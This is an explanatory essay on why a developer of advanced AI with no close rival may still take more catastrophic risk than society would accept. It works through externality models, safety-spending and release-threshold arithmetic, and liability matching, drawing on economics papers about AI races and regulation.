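# The gap between what an AI catastrophe costs a lone developer and what it costs the world

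## Why removing rivals does not remove the incentive to take too much risk

A lone developer is a firm, a state or a joint project that builds advanced artificial intelligence with no rival close enough to affect its choices. It may still take more risk than the rest of the world would accept, because it would bear only a small part of the total harm from a catastrophe. Economists know this pattern from pollution. But most formal work on AI developers' incentives has focused on races between developers, and so has the public debate. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) described the usual obstacle as a firm's reasoning that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

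Suppose one company is two years ahead of everyone else and has a new system ready for release. It could test the system for another year and still be a year ahead, so fear of a rival gives it no reason to skip the tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue more generally, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that the wider the gap to second place, the less incentive the leader has to trade safety for speed.

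But a year of testing still costs the company twelve months of revenue. The company bears all of that loss, while most of the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, goes to people who do not own the company, work for it or buy from it. A company that considers only its own finances may therefore release without waiting. Race pressure can lead to the same mistake, but removing rivals removes only that pressure, and most of the harm from a disaster would still fall on people outside the company.

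### A factory with the river to itself

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no say in it. A factory that empties dye into a river saves the price of a filter, but the dye spoils farmers' fields and kills anglers' fish downstream. Competition can make this worse if a manager who buys the filter then loses customers to a cheaper, dirtier plant. But the only factory in the valley would have much the same incentive to pollute, because its owner would still save the price of the filter while the harm fell on people downstream.

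The owner would choose differently if the owner also drank from the river, and how differently would depend on the owner's share of the total damage. The same applies to an AI developer. The global cost of a catastrophe (L) is the total loss to everyone counted. The private catastrophe cost is the part of that loss that the developer bears or takes into account when it decides. The internalised share (φ) is the private cost divided by the global cost. It is 1 when the developer bears or takes into account the whole loss, and 0 when it ignores the harm. The part the developer leaves out is external harm. The developer's choice is compared with that of a global planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts every person's gains and losses equally.

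In an invented example, the extra year of testing costs the company $10 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The catastrophe would cost people now alive $10 trillion, and the company would lose $200 billion of that, so φ is 0.02. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to the company, which is less than the testing costs, so it releases now. The planner tests, because the same reduction is worth $100 billion to the planner.

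That calculation includes no rival. The lone developer would still take some precautions, and would pay for the year of testing out of self-interest if it cost $1 billion. If it cost $200 billion, both the developer and the planner would refuse it. They disagree only about tests that cost between $2 billion and $100 billion, and the width of that range depends on φ.

### What changes as firms leave the race

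There is a serious case for having fewer developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed brings AGI sooner and raises the firm's chance of building it first, but leaves less for safety and so raises the chance of "doom". In the model, if the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the chance that it arrives unsafely goes up.

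In the model, firms shift resources from speed to safety as their number falls. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer of them than a critical number, but they race above that number too, even though the expected value is then negative. In an account published in June by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number, and with few firms more money may make development safer.

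Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare market structures and conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Their abstract contains no comparison between a single firm and a planner who counts people outside the industry, and the firms' own losses drive the behaviour Dziuda describes. The paper is therefore good theoretical support for the claim that a lone firm would be more careful than a crowd of competitors, but it leaves open whether a lone firm would be careful enough.

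An earlier model by one of the three shows that the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of players and on how strongly their contest favours the better technology. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but beyond some unknown point they set off a catastrophe that strikes every player. In one case, the prize is worth a tenth of each player's loss from a catastrophe. If the contest favours the stronger technology moderately (an exponent of 3 in Polborn's contest rule), his formula gives a chance of catastrophe of about 6.7 per cent with two players and 2.6 per cent with ten. With an exponent of 30, a small technical lead nearly decides the contest, and the chance with two players is about 42 per cent. All three figures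 are for the least risky outcome that the players can sustain.

The outcome in this model is worst with two players, whereas in the later paper every additional firm adds risk. Both models imply that reducing the field to a single developer lowers risk. Polborn writes that a single developer would choose a safer level, and his payoff function supports this, because the best choice with one player is to run no risk at all.

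That zero depends on two assumptions, and a real lone developer would meet neither. First, the model assumes that a more powerful system is useful only for beating a rival, so a player without a rival gains nothing from loosening the restrictions. The company with the two-year lead would gain a year's revenue. Second, the model has no bystanders, since everyone the catastrophe can hurt is a player with a say in how much risk to take. Polborn contrasts his model with ordinary externality problems, in which each party's share of the damage shrinks as the number of parties grows. In his model, each player's loss stays the same because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die."

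The remark gives the best reason to doubt that the gap matters for the very worst outcomes, which is that a developer who would die in the catastrophe has a strong personal reason to avoid it. But this does not mean φ is 1, because a person who accepts a small risk of death for a large reward weighs one life against that reward, while a planner would have to weigh billions.

Fudenberg and Koh's model makes it possible to examine external harm separately from rivalry. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at its own slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a continuing chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Lost profit is the only harm the firms suffer, as the economists say in a note, where they add that firms would find it easier to hold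 back if they took any social losses into account.

Suppose the two firms start level at the threshold and choose together, as one developer would, between racing forever and keeping pace with safety forever. Keeping pace is more profitable only if the yearly rate of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed. If profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both race and safety moves at half speed (illustrative numbers, not estimates), the cut-off is 5 per cent a year. At a constant rate of 4 per cent, the pair earns more by racing, even though the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three.

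The firms in that example race even though neither fears the other, because their calculation includes their own profits but nobody else's losses. When the disaster rate is high enough, the same calculation favors holding back, and the paper's main result is that self-interest can then sustain restraint even between real rivals. But the point at which restraint begins depends on profits and the speed of safety research, not on how many people the disaster would kill.

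### The market failure without the race

Askell and colleagues, who all listed the AI company OpenAI as their affiliation, describe this underlying failure before they discuss competition, though most of their paper is about the race problem. They argue that companies in a well-functioning market have reasons to make safe products, because informed customers pay less for dangerous goods, injured people sue, and regulators impose penalties. The argument weakens when the injured person is not a customer. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside.

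AI is expected to harm third parties often. Courts buy software that estimates whether an accused person will reoffend, and the accused suffers if the estimate is biased. A flawed system in critical infrastructure could harm a large part of society that has no dealings with the company that built it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that courts would struggle to attribute them to one firm. Others could exceed what any firm or insurer can pay.

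The paper then considers a company that is sure of being first, and argues that it will invest in safety to the extent that regulators, liability law and market forces give it reason to. An assured lead removes the penalty for going slowly but does not increase the penalty for causing harm. A footnote adds that if the company could also keep later competitors out, its market incentives to invest in responsible development would probably weaken, though they would not vanish. Customers who dislike the risks of a monopolist's product have nowhere else to go. Removing rivals can therefore lower φ slightly even as it ends the race.

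In the same paper, Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies have many rivals and gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet don't appear to be in a race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made these companies bear more of the cost of their safety failures, though they do not test this. If they are right, firms in a crowded industry can be careful when they bear the cost of the harm they cause, while a single developer with a low φ lacks that reason to be careful.

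Askell and colleagues also warn against taking the profit-only company too literally, because companies consist of people, many of whom care how their products affect others. They treat the pure profit-seeker as a worst case and do not find it plausible. By definition, φ includes harm that the developer weighs as well as harm that it bears, so conscience can raise φ above what the company's accounts would show. How much it does so is an empirical question, and nobody has a good measure of it.

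The broad diagnosis has since become standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares AI harms with those of pollution and tobacco, because many are externalities, which society may bear instead of the developers. It adds that market actors may systematically invest too little in reducing a risk when a long time passes between an action and its consequences. Neither point depends on the number of firms. The report makes a separate argument about competition, using the example of early airlines that cut corners on safety when margins were thin. The evidence is mostly economic theory and analogy with other industries, and the report notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking.

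Expert opinion offers some support for this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The specialists rated general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies as most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the general public as most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues infer from this that incentives are misaligned. Because the ratings are opinions about responsibility and vulnerability, they indicate the direction of the gap but don't provide a value for φ.

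### Who goes uncounted

A lone developer may leave three groups of people out when it weighs risks. The closest group is people outside the firm. Shareholders and staff are inside it, and customers are partly inside, because the firm loses their business if it hurts them and they find out. Bystanders can rely only on the courts, the regulator and the firm's conscience.

Harm to people outside the country is another cost the developer may not bear, and it matters most when the developer is a state. A government that runs its own AI project has reason to care about its citizens as a whole, which no firm does, but it has less reason to care about foreigners, who neither vote for it nor pay its taxes. Regulation of a private developer can also overlook harm to foreigners. Askell and colleagues cite a proposal to create an international AI agency because the external effects of AI cross national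 borders.

The last group is people not yet born. A catastrophe that kills everyone now alive also prevents later generations from existing, and a lesser one may leave later generations a much poorer world. Askell and colleagues observe that future generations cannot penalise a company or stop it. They cannot refuse its product or sue, and they have no government of their own to negotiate for them. Even a state that considered the harm to everyone now living, at home and abroad, could still leave them out.

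## How much safety a lone developer buys: the calculation step by step

The company with the two-year lead only had to decide whether to test for one extra year. A real developer decides how much money or time to put into safety, whether to release a system at all, and how fast to build the next one. The internalised share φ affects these decisions in different ways. A developer that counts only a twenty-fifth of the harm might spend more than half as much on safety as a global planner would, and still run twenty-five times the planner's risk.

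Little published work covers this case directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) derives how much safety profit-seeking firms buy along the AI supply chain, where companies that build products on a model want it to be safer because they too bear safety-related costs. But it leaves out catastrophic risks. The spending calculation here is ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic, not taken from a published paper. Its dollar figures are illustrations, not estimates, and L covers only people now alive.

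### Spending until the next dollar is not worth it

Let s be safety spending and p(s) the residual risk, the chance of catastrophe that remains at that level of spending. The developer bears or weighs a loss of φL, so the total cost it tries to keep down is

s + p(s)φL.

The first term rises with spending and the second falls. The developer picks the s that minimizes their sum. The planner solves the same problem with φ equal to 1.

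The answer depends on how quickly money lowers the risk. A simple assumption is that each further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, which gives

p(s) = p₀e^(−ks).

Here p₀ is the risk with no safety spending, and k measures how effective the spending is. If k is one per $10 billion, each $10 billion spent divides the risk by e, or about 2.7.

The developer should stop at the point where one more dollar lowers its expected loss by exactly one dollar. One more dollar lowers the risk by k·p(s), which is worth k·p(s)·φL to the developer. Setting this equal to 1 gives the residual risk:

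p = 1/(kφL).

The planner's residual risk is 1/(kL), so the developer accepts 1/φ times as much risk as the planner. The developer spends s = ln(kp₀φL)/k, which is ln(1/φ)/k less than the planner spends. This difference grows only with the logarithm of 1/φ, so the spending gap can look modest even when the risk gap is very large.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, and that the chance of it without any safety spending is 10 per cent. The planner spends about $69 billion and leaves a risk of 0.01 per cent. A developer with a φ of 4 per cent has $4 trillion at stake, so it spends about $37 billion and leaves a risk of 0.25 per cent.

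The planner and the developer both stop spending on safety when the expected loss they count has fallen to $10 billion, because beyond that point another dollar saves less than a dollar. The planner counts a loss of $100 trillion, so it stops when the risk of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, while the developer counts only $4 trillion and stops at 0.25 per cent. At the developer's level of risk, the expected loss to the world is $250 billion. The developer spends $32 billion less on safety than the planner would, which raises the world's expected loss by $240 billion. If it spent one more billion, its own expected loss would fall by about $0.95 billion and the world's by $24 billion.

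Comparing the two budgets is a poor way to measure the gap when spending works this well, because the last few billion account for most of the difference in risk. Someone who saw only the budgets would probably conclude that this developer took safety fairly seriously.

The starting risk p₀ does not appear in the formula for residual risk. If it were 50 per cent instead of 10, the planner and the developer would each spend $16 billion more and end with the same residual risks as before, 0.01 and 0.25 per cent respectively. A self-interested developer who learns that a technology is more dangerous than people thought therefore spends more on safety, but the developer's choice is no closer to the planner's.

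This has a limit, because spending cannot go below zero. The first dollar of safety spending is worth kp₀φL to the developer, which in the example equals one dollar when φL is $0.1 trillion, or when φ is 0.1 per cent. However far φ falls below that level, the developer spends nothing on safety and the risk stays at 10 per cent, a thousand times the planner's level.

How far a developer cuts the risk depends on the price of safety. If dividing the risk by e cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, a developer would need $1 trillion at stake before it spent anything. The developer with a φ of 4 per cent would then spend $139 billion and leave a risk of 2.5 per cent, while the planner would spend $461 billion and leave a risk of 0.1 per cent. The developer's risk would still be 25 times the planner's, but both risks would be ten times higher than at the $10 billion price.

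### If safety gets harder to buy

The assumption that every $10 billion divides the risk by the same factor is optimistic. The developer may take the cheapest precautions first, and later ones may cost more for each bit of risk they remove. Suppose instead that spending multiplies the starting risk by 1/(1 + s), where s is the amount spent in units of $10 billion. Then the first halving of the risk costs $10 billion, the second costs another $20 billion, and the third another $40 billion.

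With this curve, the same calculation gives a residual risk of √(p₀/φL), where L is also in units of $10 billion. The developer's risk is now √(1/φ) times the planner's, so when φ is 4 per cent it is 5 times the planner's instead of 25. The results for several values of φ, with the same loss and the same starting risk of 10 per cent, are as follows.

| Share of the harm counted (φ) | Spending, if each $10 billion divides risk by e | Residual risk | Spending, if risk falls as 1/(1 + s) | Residual risk |
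|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (planner) | $69 billion | 0.01% | $306 billion | 0.32% |
| 10% | $46 billion | 0.1% | $90 billion | 1.0% |
| 4% | $37 billion | 0.25% | $53 billion | 1.6% |
| 1% | $23 billion | 1% | $22 billion | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | nothing | 10% | nothing | 10% |

The problem can be larger even when the ratio between the risks is smaller. On the slower curve, the developer with a φ of 4 per cent spends $253 billion less than the planner but raises the world's expected loss by nearly $1.3 trillion. The net cost to the world is about $1 trillion, compared with about $208 billion on the faster curve. When safety is hard to buy, the planner keeps spending long after the developer has stopped, so much more of the gap between them is in what they spend.

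The square root also appears in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), which models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI systems and how much to spend defending them against intruders. The chance of a successful breach falls with defensive spending in the same way as on the slower curve. When the possible loss is big enough for the firm to buy any defence, the breach probability at the firm's best choice is one divided by the square root of an index of that loss.

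Choi then adds harm to outsiders. If outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses, total damage is (1 + e) times the firm's loss. A planner who controls both deployment and defence solves the same problem as the firm, with the loss multiplied by (1 + e). φ is therefore 1/(1 + e), so the developer with a φ of 4 per cent has an e of 24, and its breach probability is five times the planner's. Choi studies data breaches at ordinary companies, but the same scaling applies to any model in which the developer and the planner differ only in the size of the loss they count.

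Nobody knows which curve AI safety work follows, if either, so the value of k is a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these measures work in the long term.

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published what became a standard model of how much a firm should spend to protect its data. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates their result that, for both classes of risk curve they considered, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. The same limit applies to the two curves used here. With no safety spending, our developer's expected loss is 10 per cent of $4 trillion, or $400 billion, so it would never spend more than about $147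 billion, regardless of how effective the spending was.

The most the planner would spend is about $3.7 trillion, twenty-five times the developer's maximum. If dividing the risk by e cost $3.7 trillion, the planner would spend the full amount to cut the risk from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent, while the developer would spend nothing.

Real firms may spend less than is optimal even for themselves. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a research report building on Gordon and Loeb's model, points out that a firm cannot observe the cost of a breach that never happened. A manager can later show the revenue from a new product, but has to estimate the losses that security spending prevented. The report argues that private firms are strongly biased toward projects that bring in revenue. If AI developers have the same bias, φ alone understates how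 far their spending falls below the planner's.

Part of the risk may also remain however much is spent. Suppose 1 of the original 10 percentage points cannot be removed, and the rest falls by a factor of e with each $10 billion spent. The planner then ends up with a total risk of 1.01 per cent and the developer with 1.25 per cent, so the developer's smaller budget makes little difference to safety. But at a risk of 1.01 per cent, the world's expected loss is still about $1 trillion, and the planner would release the system only if it were worth more than that. The developer's own expected loss is $50 billion.

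### Whether to release the system

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a formula for this decision. Tan mainly studies a race between two players to deploy AGI, but one result covers a developer without a close rival. V is the value of the system to whoever deploys it, and I is the cost of the investment. With probability π, the system is aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with human welfare, and the developer gets V. With probability 1 − π, it is misaligned and causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D.

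If the winner takes the whole prize, the developer's expected gain from deployment is πV − (1 − π)D − I. This is positive only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

which Tan calls the survival threshold. He argues that a leader will follow this rule if it has reliable evidence that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. With a rival close behind, D drops out of the leader's comparison and the threshold falls to I/π.

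Tan's planner adds up the payoffs of both players. Each of them suffers D in a catastrophe, so the planner's deployment threshold is

(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

With an investment cost of 1, a 90 per cent chance of alignment and a loss of 100 for each player in a catastrophe, the lone developer deploys once the system is worth 12.2, while the planner waits until it is worth 23.3. Tan concludes that a developer that fully counts its own ruin still deploys too early, because it leaves out the other player's ruin.

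Tan leaves a full treatment of more than two players to later work, but the planner's sum is easy to extend if every party suffers the same loss. With 25 such parties, each bears 4 per cent of the total, the same φ as in the spending example. The developer's threshold is still 12.2, but the planner's rises to 279.

A system worth 50 falls between the two. Deploying it gives the developer an expected gain of 34 but leaves the 25 parties together, including the developer, with an expected loss of 206. To break even, the developer needs the risk of catastrophe to be no higher than about 33 per cent, while the planner needs it to be below 2 per cent.

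The planner's threshold is 23 times the developer's. This is close to 1/φ, which is 25, and falls short only because the planner and the developer each count the investment cost once. The deployment threshold is therefore almost proportional to φ, whereas safety spending on the faster curve depended on φ only logarithmically. A developer might spend close to the planner's amount on safety research and still release systems that the planner would hold back. These thresholds treat V as the entire benefit of deployment. If outsiders also benefit, the planner's threshold is lower.

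Tan's thresholds are break-even points, and he leaves the best time to deploy for future research. A developer with no rival has good reason to wait beyond the break-even point, because in his model the probability of misalignment falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research. Suppose the system would be worth 50 whenever it came out, safety research reduced the risk at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year (about 39 per cent each year), and both the developer and the planner discounted the future at 6 per cent a year. The developer would break even after a little over two years, but its best choice would be to wait 6.7 years, until the risk had fallen to 3.5 per cent.

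This counts in the lone developer's favor, since waiting alone has cut the risk it accepts by a factor of nine. The planner, with the same 25 parties to consider, would wait 12.4 years and deploy at a risk of 0.2 per cent. The extra wait is less than twice the developer's own wait, but the developer's risk is 17 times the planner's. Delay works like money on the faster curve, because each further unit of either removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk.

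A developer that counts too little of the harm deploys too much and spends too little on defence, and each mistake makes the other worse. In Choi's example for financial services, outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does, so φ is one half. On the model's scale, a firm that faced no cyber risk would choose a deployment level of 4, and one that considers only the risk to itself chooses 1.84. Choi's formula gives 0.53 for a planner who controls both deployment and defence. A regulator who can limit deployment but cannot make the firm spend more on defence would set a lower limit, 0.26, because the firm's defences are too weak for the harm at stake. Choi uses these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate what banks should do.

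### How fast to build

A developer that has deployed one system usually goes on to build a stronger one. Fudenberg and Koh's profit-only model becomes a model of a lone firm choosing its speed when β, the effect of a rival's progress on profits, is set to zero.

The firm's yearly profit then grows at rate α if it races, and at gα, without risk, if it keeps pace with safety research (g is again the speed of that research relative to racing). Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, and h the yearly hazard of disaster while it is ahead of safety, taken as constant. Keeping pace forever is worth 1/(r − gα) times the current year's profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − α + h) times the current year's profit, because the chance of losing everything works like an extra discount rate. Comparing the two, racing is worth more when

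h < (1 − g)α.

Suppose racing profits grow by 4 per cent a year, safety research moves at half the speed of racing, and the discount rate is 6 per cent. Keeping pace with safety research is then worth 25 years of current profit to the firm. Racing is worth more, so the firm races, whenever the hazard is below 2 per cent a year. At a hazard of 1 per cent, racing is worth 33 years of current profit, even though it carries about a one in ten chance of disaster each decade and a 50 per cent chance within 70 years.

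The discount rate drops out of the inequality, so when the hazard is constant, a more patient firm is no more careful. Patience matters in Fudenberg and Koh's fuller model, where the hazard can rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years, so it has more reason to hold back.

Suppose a disaster also costs people outside the firm 1,000 times the firm's yearly profit at the time. If the hazard is 1 per cent a year, their expected loss from each year of racing is ten times that year's profit. A planner who counts this loss along with the profits would allow racing only if the hazard were below about 0.05 per cent a year, one-fortieth of the level the firm accepts.

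The planner's limit is φ(1 − g)α, the firm's own limit multiplied by the internalised share, φ. The firm's stake is the 25 years of profit it could have had by keeping pace. Dividing that by the total, which also includes the outsiders' 1,000, makes φ about 2.4 per cent. The size of the external loss and the way it grows are both assumptions. If the loss stayed fixed at 1,000 times today's profit while the firm's profits kept growing, the planner's limit would be about 0.13 per cent.

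Between 0.05 and 2 per cent, the planner keeps pace with safety and runs no risk, while the firm races on until disaster eventually comes. This differs from safety spending, where both were cautious but to different degrees. Partial caution has no value in this version of the model, because a firm slightly ahead of safety faces the same hazard as one far ahead. If the hazard rose with distance, a firm might stop part of the way, and its choice would differ less from the planner's.

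Faster growth makes the firm willing to accept more risk. If racing profits grew by 20 per cent a year and the discount rate were 22 per cent, the firm would race at any hazard below 10 per cent a year. Disaster would then cost the firm about eight years' worth of current profit and φ would fall below 1 per cent, so the planner's limit would rise only to about 0.08 per cent.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect. In the original example, if safety research moved at nine-tenths of racing speed instead of half, the firm would give up less growth by keeping pace with it, and would do so at any hazard above 0.4 per cent a year. The planner's limit would also fall, to about 0.016 per cent. That would leave a much narrower range of hazards at which the firm would race and the planner would not.

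## When the developer also misses part of the benefit

The deployment thresholds from Tan's model assume that the developer's gain is the whole benefit of releasing a system. But many people pay less for an AI system than it is worth to them, and economists call the difference consumer surplus. A developer that ignores outsiders' losses presumably ignores this gain too. Ignoring the gain makes it too slow to release a system, which could cancel out the haste that comes from ignoring the losses. This is the main theoretical objection to the claim that a lone developer takes too much risk.

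The objection changes the answer for the company with the two-year lead. The year of testing costs that company $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the planner. If customers would have gained $90 billion from using the system during that year, the delay costs the world $100 billion in total, so the planner no longer has a reason to prefer testing.

If customers gain nine times as much as the company, the planner and the company disagree only about tests that cost the company between $2 billion and $10 billion, instead of between $2 billion and $100 billion. If customers gain 49 times as much, the planner and the company agree about every test.

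Customers' gains also affect how fast the planner would build. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm's limit on the yearly hazard was 2 per cent and the planner's was about 0.05 per cent. Keeping pace with safety was worth 25 years of current profit to the firm. If customers gain nine times the firm's profit, they receive benefits worth another 225 years of profit, so a disaster destroys benefits worth 250 years of profit and does other harm worth 1,000. The planner's limit is then 2 per cent multiplied by 250/1,250, or 0.4 per cent, which is eight times the planner's earlier limit but still a fifth of the firm's.

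### The monopolist's high price

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan made a similar argument about pollution. Suppose the factory on the river is the only cloth maker in its region. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $40 of damage downstream, and the factory can sell Q units at 100 − Q dollars each. Competing factories would drive the price down to $20 and sell 80 units. The lone factory sells 40 units at $60, because selling more would lower the price of every unit.

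The best output for everyone is the one at which the price equals the full cost, including the damage. That cost is $60 a unit, so the best output is 40 units, which is what the factory already makes. The owner ignores the farmers' losses, which raises output, and overcharges customers, which lowers it, and here the two effects cancel. A tax of $40 a unit would cut output to 20 and make the region worse off. But this result depends on the numbers. If each unit did $70 of damage, the best output would be 10 units and the factory would still make 40.

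According to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, Buchanan concluded that policies that make firms pay for all the damage they do belong only in "situations of competition". Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from taxing pollution for all the damage it does would probably be much larger than any loss from monopoly pricing.

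Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, weighed these two effects in a model of the US cement industry, which a few producers dominate. Microeconomic Insights reports that if a ton of carbon does $45 of damage, the best carbon tax for inland plants is only $15 a ton. Imports hardly reach the inland markets, so the best tax is probably this low because of the producers' market power. Buchanan's effect can therefore be large in a real industry.

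The comparison with cement carries over to AI only in part. Cement plants emit more carbon with each ton they make, but an AI catastrophe may not depend on how many customers the developer has. A lone developer that sets a high price and loses half its potential customers has still built and released the system. The number of customers may hardly matter if the danger is that the system escapes human control. But if the danger is misuse by customers, a high price probably reduces the risk by keeping some of them away.

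### When the developer's timing matches the planner's

A more general form of the objection does not require risk to rise with sales. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when a firm should release an AI system that may be unsafe, starting with a firm that has no competitor.

The model has two periods. A safe system earns the firm a profit and gives consumers a surplus in each period it is on the market. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and the firm pays part of the harm as liability. If the firm releases the system in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more damage. Alternatively, the firm can spend the first period testing the system and then decide whether to release it. Every safe system passes the test, but so do some unsafe ones.

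Choi and colleagues prove that the firm's timing matches the planner's if and only if

external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit.

Let b be the developer's share of the total benefit. The condition is then that b equals φ, the developer's share of the harm. A developer that gets a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm values every option at a tenth of its value to the world, so it ranks the options in the same order as the planner.

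Suppose a safe system brings $10 billion in profit and $90 billion in consumer surplus each period, and an unsafe one does $1,000 billion of harm. The firm keeps a tenth of the benefit, so a liability of $100 billion, a tenth of the harm, aligns its timing with the planner's. The firm is too hasty if its liability is $20 billion and too cautious if it is $300 billion. If the test catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems and both periods count equally, the paper's formulas give these limits.

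| Firm's liability | Releases at once if the chance that the system is unsafe is below | Otherwise tests first, and releases after a clean result, if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 38% | 71% |
| $100 billion (same as planner) | 11% | 33% |
| $300 billion | 4% | 14% |

If the system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the planner tests first, and the world can expect to gain $40 billion. The firm with the low liability releases at once, which leaves the world with an expected loss of $40 billion. The firm with the high liability never releases the system, so the world forgoes the $40 billion gain.

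In this model, if a test catches fewer than half of unsafe systems and the periods count equally, neither the firm nor the planner uses it. Both either release at once or never release, because releasing the system to the public gives better information than the test. Skipping the test is sensible only if the firm can withdraw the system and stop the harm. If nobody can reverse the catastrophe, release loses its value as an experiment, and both become more cautious. A firm whose share of the gains equals its share of the losses would still agree with the planner.

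The firm and the planner must also agree on how likely the system is to be unsafe. With a liability of $100 billion, a firm that puts the chance at 5 per cent releases at once, even if the planner puts it at 20 per cent and wants a test. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds in a related model that taxing developers for the harm they cause fails to give the best result, because developers differ in how risky they think their systems are and the regulator cannot observe these beliefs.

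Most of the paper by Choi and colleagues is about two competing firms, for which the right liability may not be enough. The first firm to release keeps more of the market, so both may release too early. They may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. A lone developer has no rival to beat or learn from, so matching the two shares would work better for it than for competing firms.

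### Why matching the shares does not fix safety spending

Testing in this model takes time but no money. When a developer delays a release, its customers share the loss because they also wait for their part of the benefit, but the developer pays for safety research alone.

Let B be the total benefit of a system that works safely, in a single period. L again covers only people now alive. If the developer releases the system after spending s on safety, its expected gain is

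(1 − p(s))bB − p(s)φL − s,

which is the same as

bB − p(s)(bB + φL) − s.

A catastrophe costs the developer its profit as well as its share of the harm, so it has bB + φL at stake. The planner has B + L at stake. If each further dollar of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the developer stops when the risk has fallen to

p = 1/(k(bB + φL)),

where k again measures how effective the spending is. The planner stops at 1/(k(B + L)).

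When b equals φ, the developer's stake is φ(B + L), so it accepts 1/φ times the planner's risk, the same ratio as in the calculation that left out benefits. The developer accepts more risk than the planner because φ scales down both its benefit and its loss, but not the price of safety.

In the example with a liability of $100 billion, the developer has $110 billion at stake and the planner has $1,100 billion. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and each $1 billion of spending divides it by e, the developer spends $2.4 billion and leaves a risk of 0.9 per cent, while the planner spends $4.7 billion and leaves 0.09 per cent. Both then rightly release the system. But by spending $2.3 billion less than the planner, the developer raises the world's expected loss by $9 billion.

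A developer that has to pay for safety alone may also decide not to release a system that would benefit the world. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a $15 billion repair would remove the risk. The repaired system would be worth $85 billion to the world after the cost of the repair. The developer would not pay for the repair, because it would earn only $10 billion from the system. If it faced a $100 billion liability for an unsafe system, it would not release the unrepaired system either, because its expected loss would be $23 billion.

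With a liability of $20 billion, the developer releases the system without the repair. It expects to gain $1 billion, while the expected loss to the world is $230 billion. Matching the shares is therefore still worth a great deal, even though it does not lead the developer to make the repair.

### How much of the value innovators keep

Historical estimates of b are low. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy had captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites his figure as around 3 per cent. Both figures are averages over an economy in which competitors copy inventions and bring prices down. A lone developer has no close competitor, so it could probably keep a larger share.

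Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American AI users in March 2026, asking each whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have wanted about $124. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion.

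The companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Adding that to the $172 billion suggests they took about 8 per cent of the value on the consumer side. Collis, a co-author of the survey, made a similar calculation for the United States in 2024 and concluded that consumers received about 93 per cent of the gains.

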